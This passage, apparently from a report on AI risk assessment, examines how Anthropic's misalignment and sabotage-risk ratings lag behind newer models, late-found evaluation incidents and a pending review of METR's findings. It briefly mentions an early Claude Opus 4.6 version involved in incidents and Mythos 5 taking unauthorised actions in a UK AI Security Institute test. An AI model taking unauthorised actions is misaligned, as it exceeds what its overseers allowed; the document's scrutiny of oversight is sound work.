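| METR's review of the automated-research section | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |

A careful review takes time. Bowman and colleagues deliberately put completeness ahead of speed, and METR's review required 11 weeks of work. But according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two newer models, Model 3 and Model 4, between August and October. By the time METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, Anthropic had more capable models that this finding did not cover.

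Evidence can also arrive late because an incident goes unnoticed. The first three evaluation incidents happened before the coverage date, but Anthropic discovered them after it. Its policy allows a risk report to discuss later developments, so Anthropic could still use the incidents to raise the rating.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident happened in January, so the evidence was already in Anthropic's records when it rated that model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" in February. One more incident might not have changed the rating, but similar incidents did change it in August. A report's coverage date sets which events it is meant to consider, but the developer may not have found everything that happened before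 that date.

The August report also left at least one known incident unresolved. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test, and in September it still planned to assess them. Until it did, a cautious reader could have treated the "low" rating as provisional, because the transcripts concerned one of the two main models that the rating covered.

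When METR's report appeared, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress. Anthropic's next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic takes the full six months and nothing requires an earlier analysis, the published misalignment rating will by then describe models and evidence from seven months earlier.
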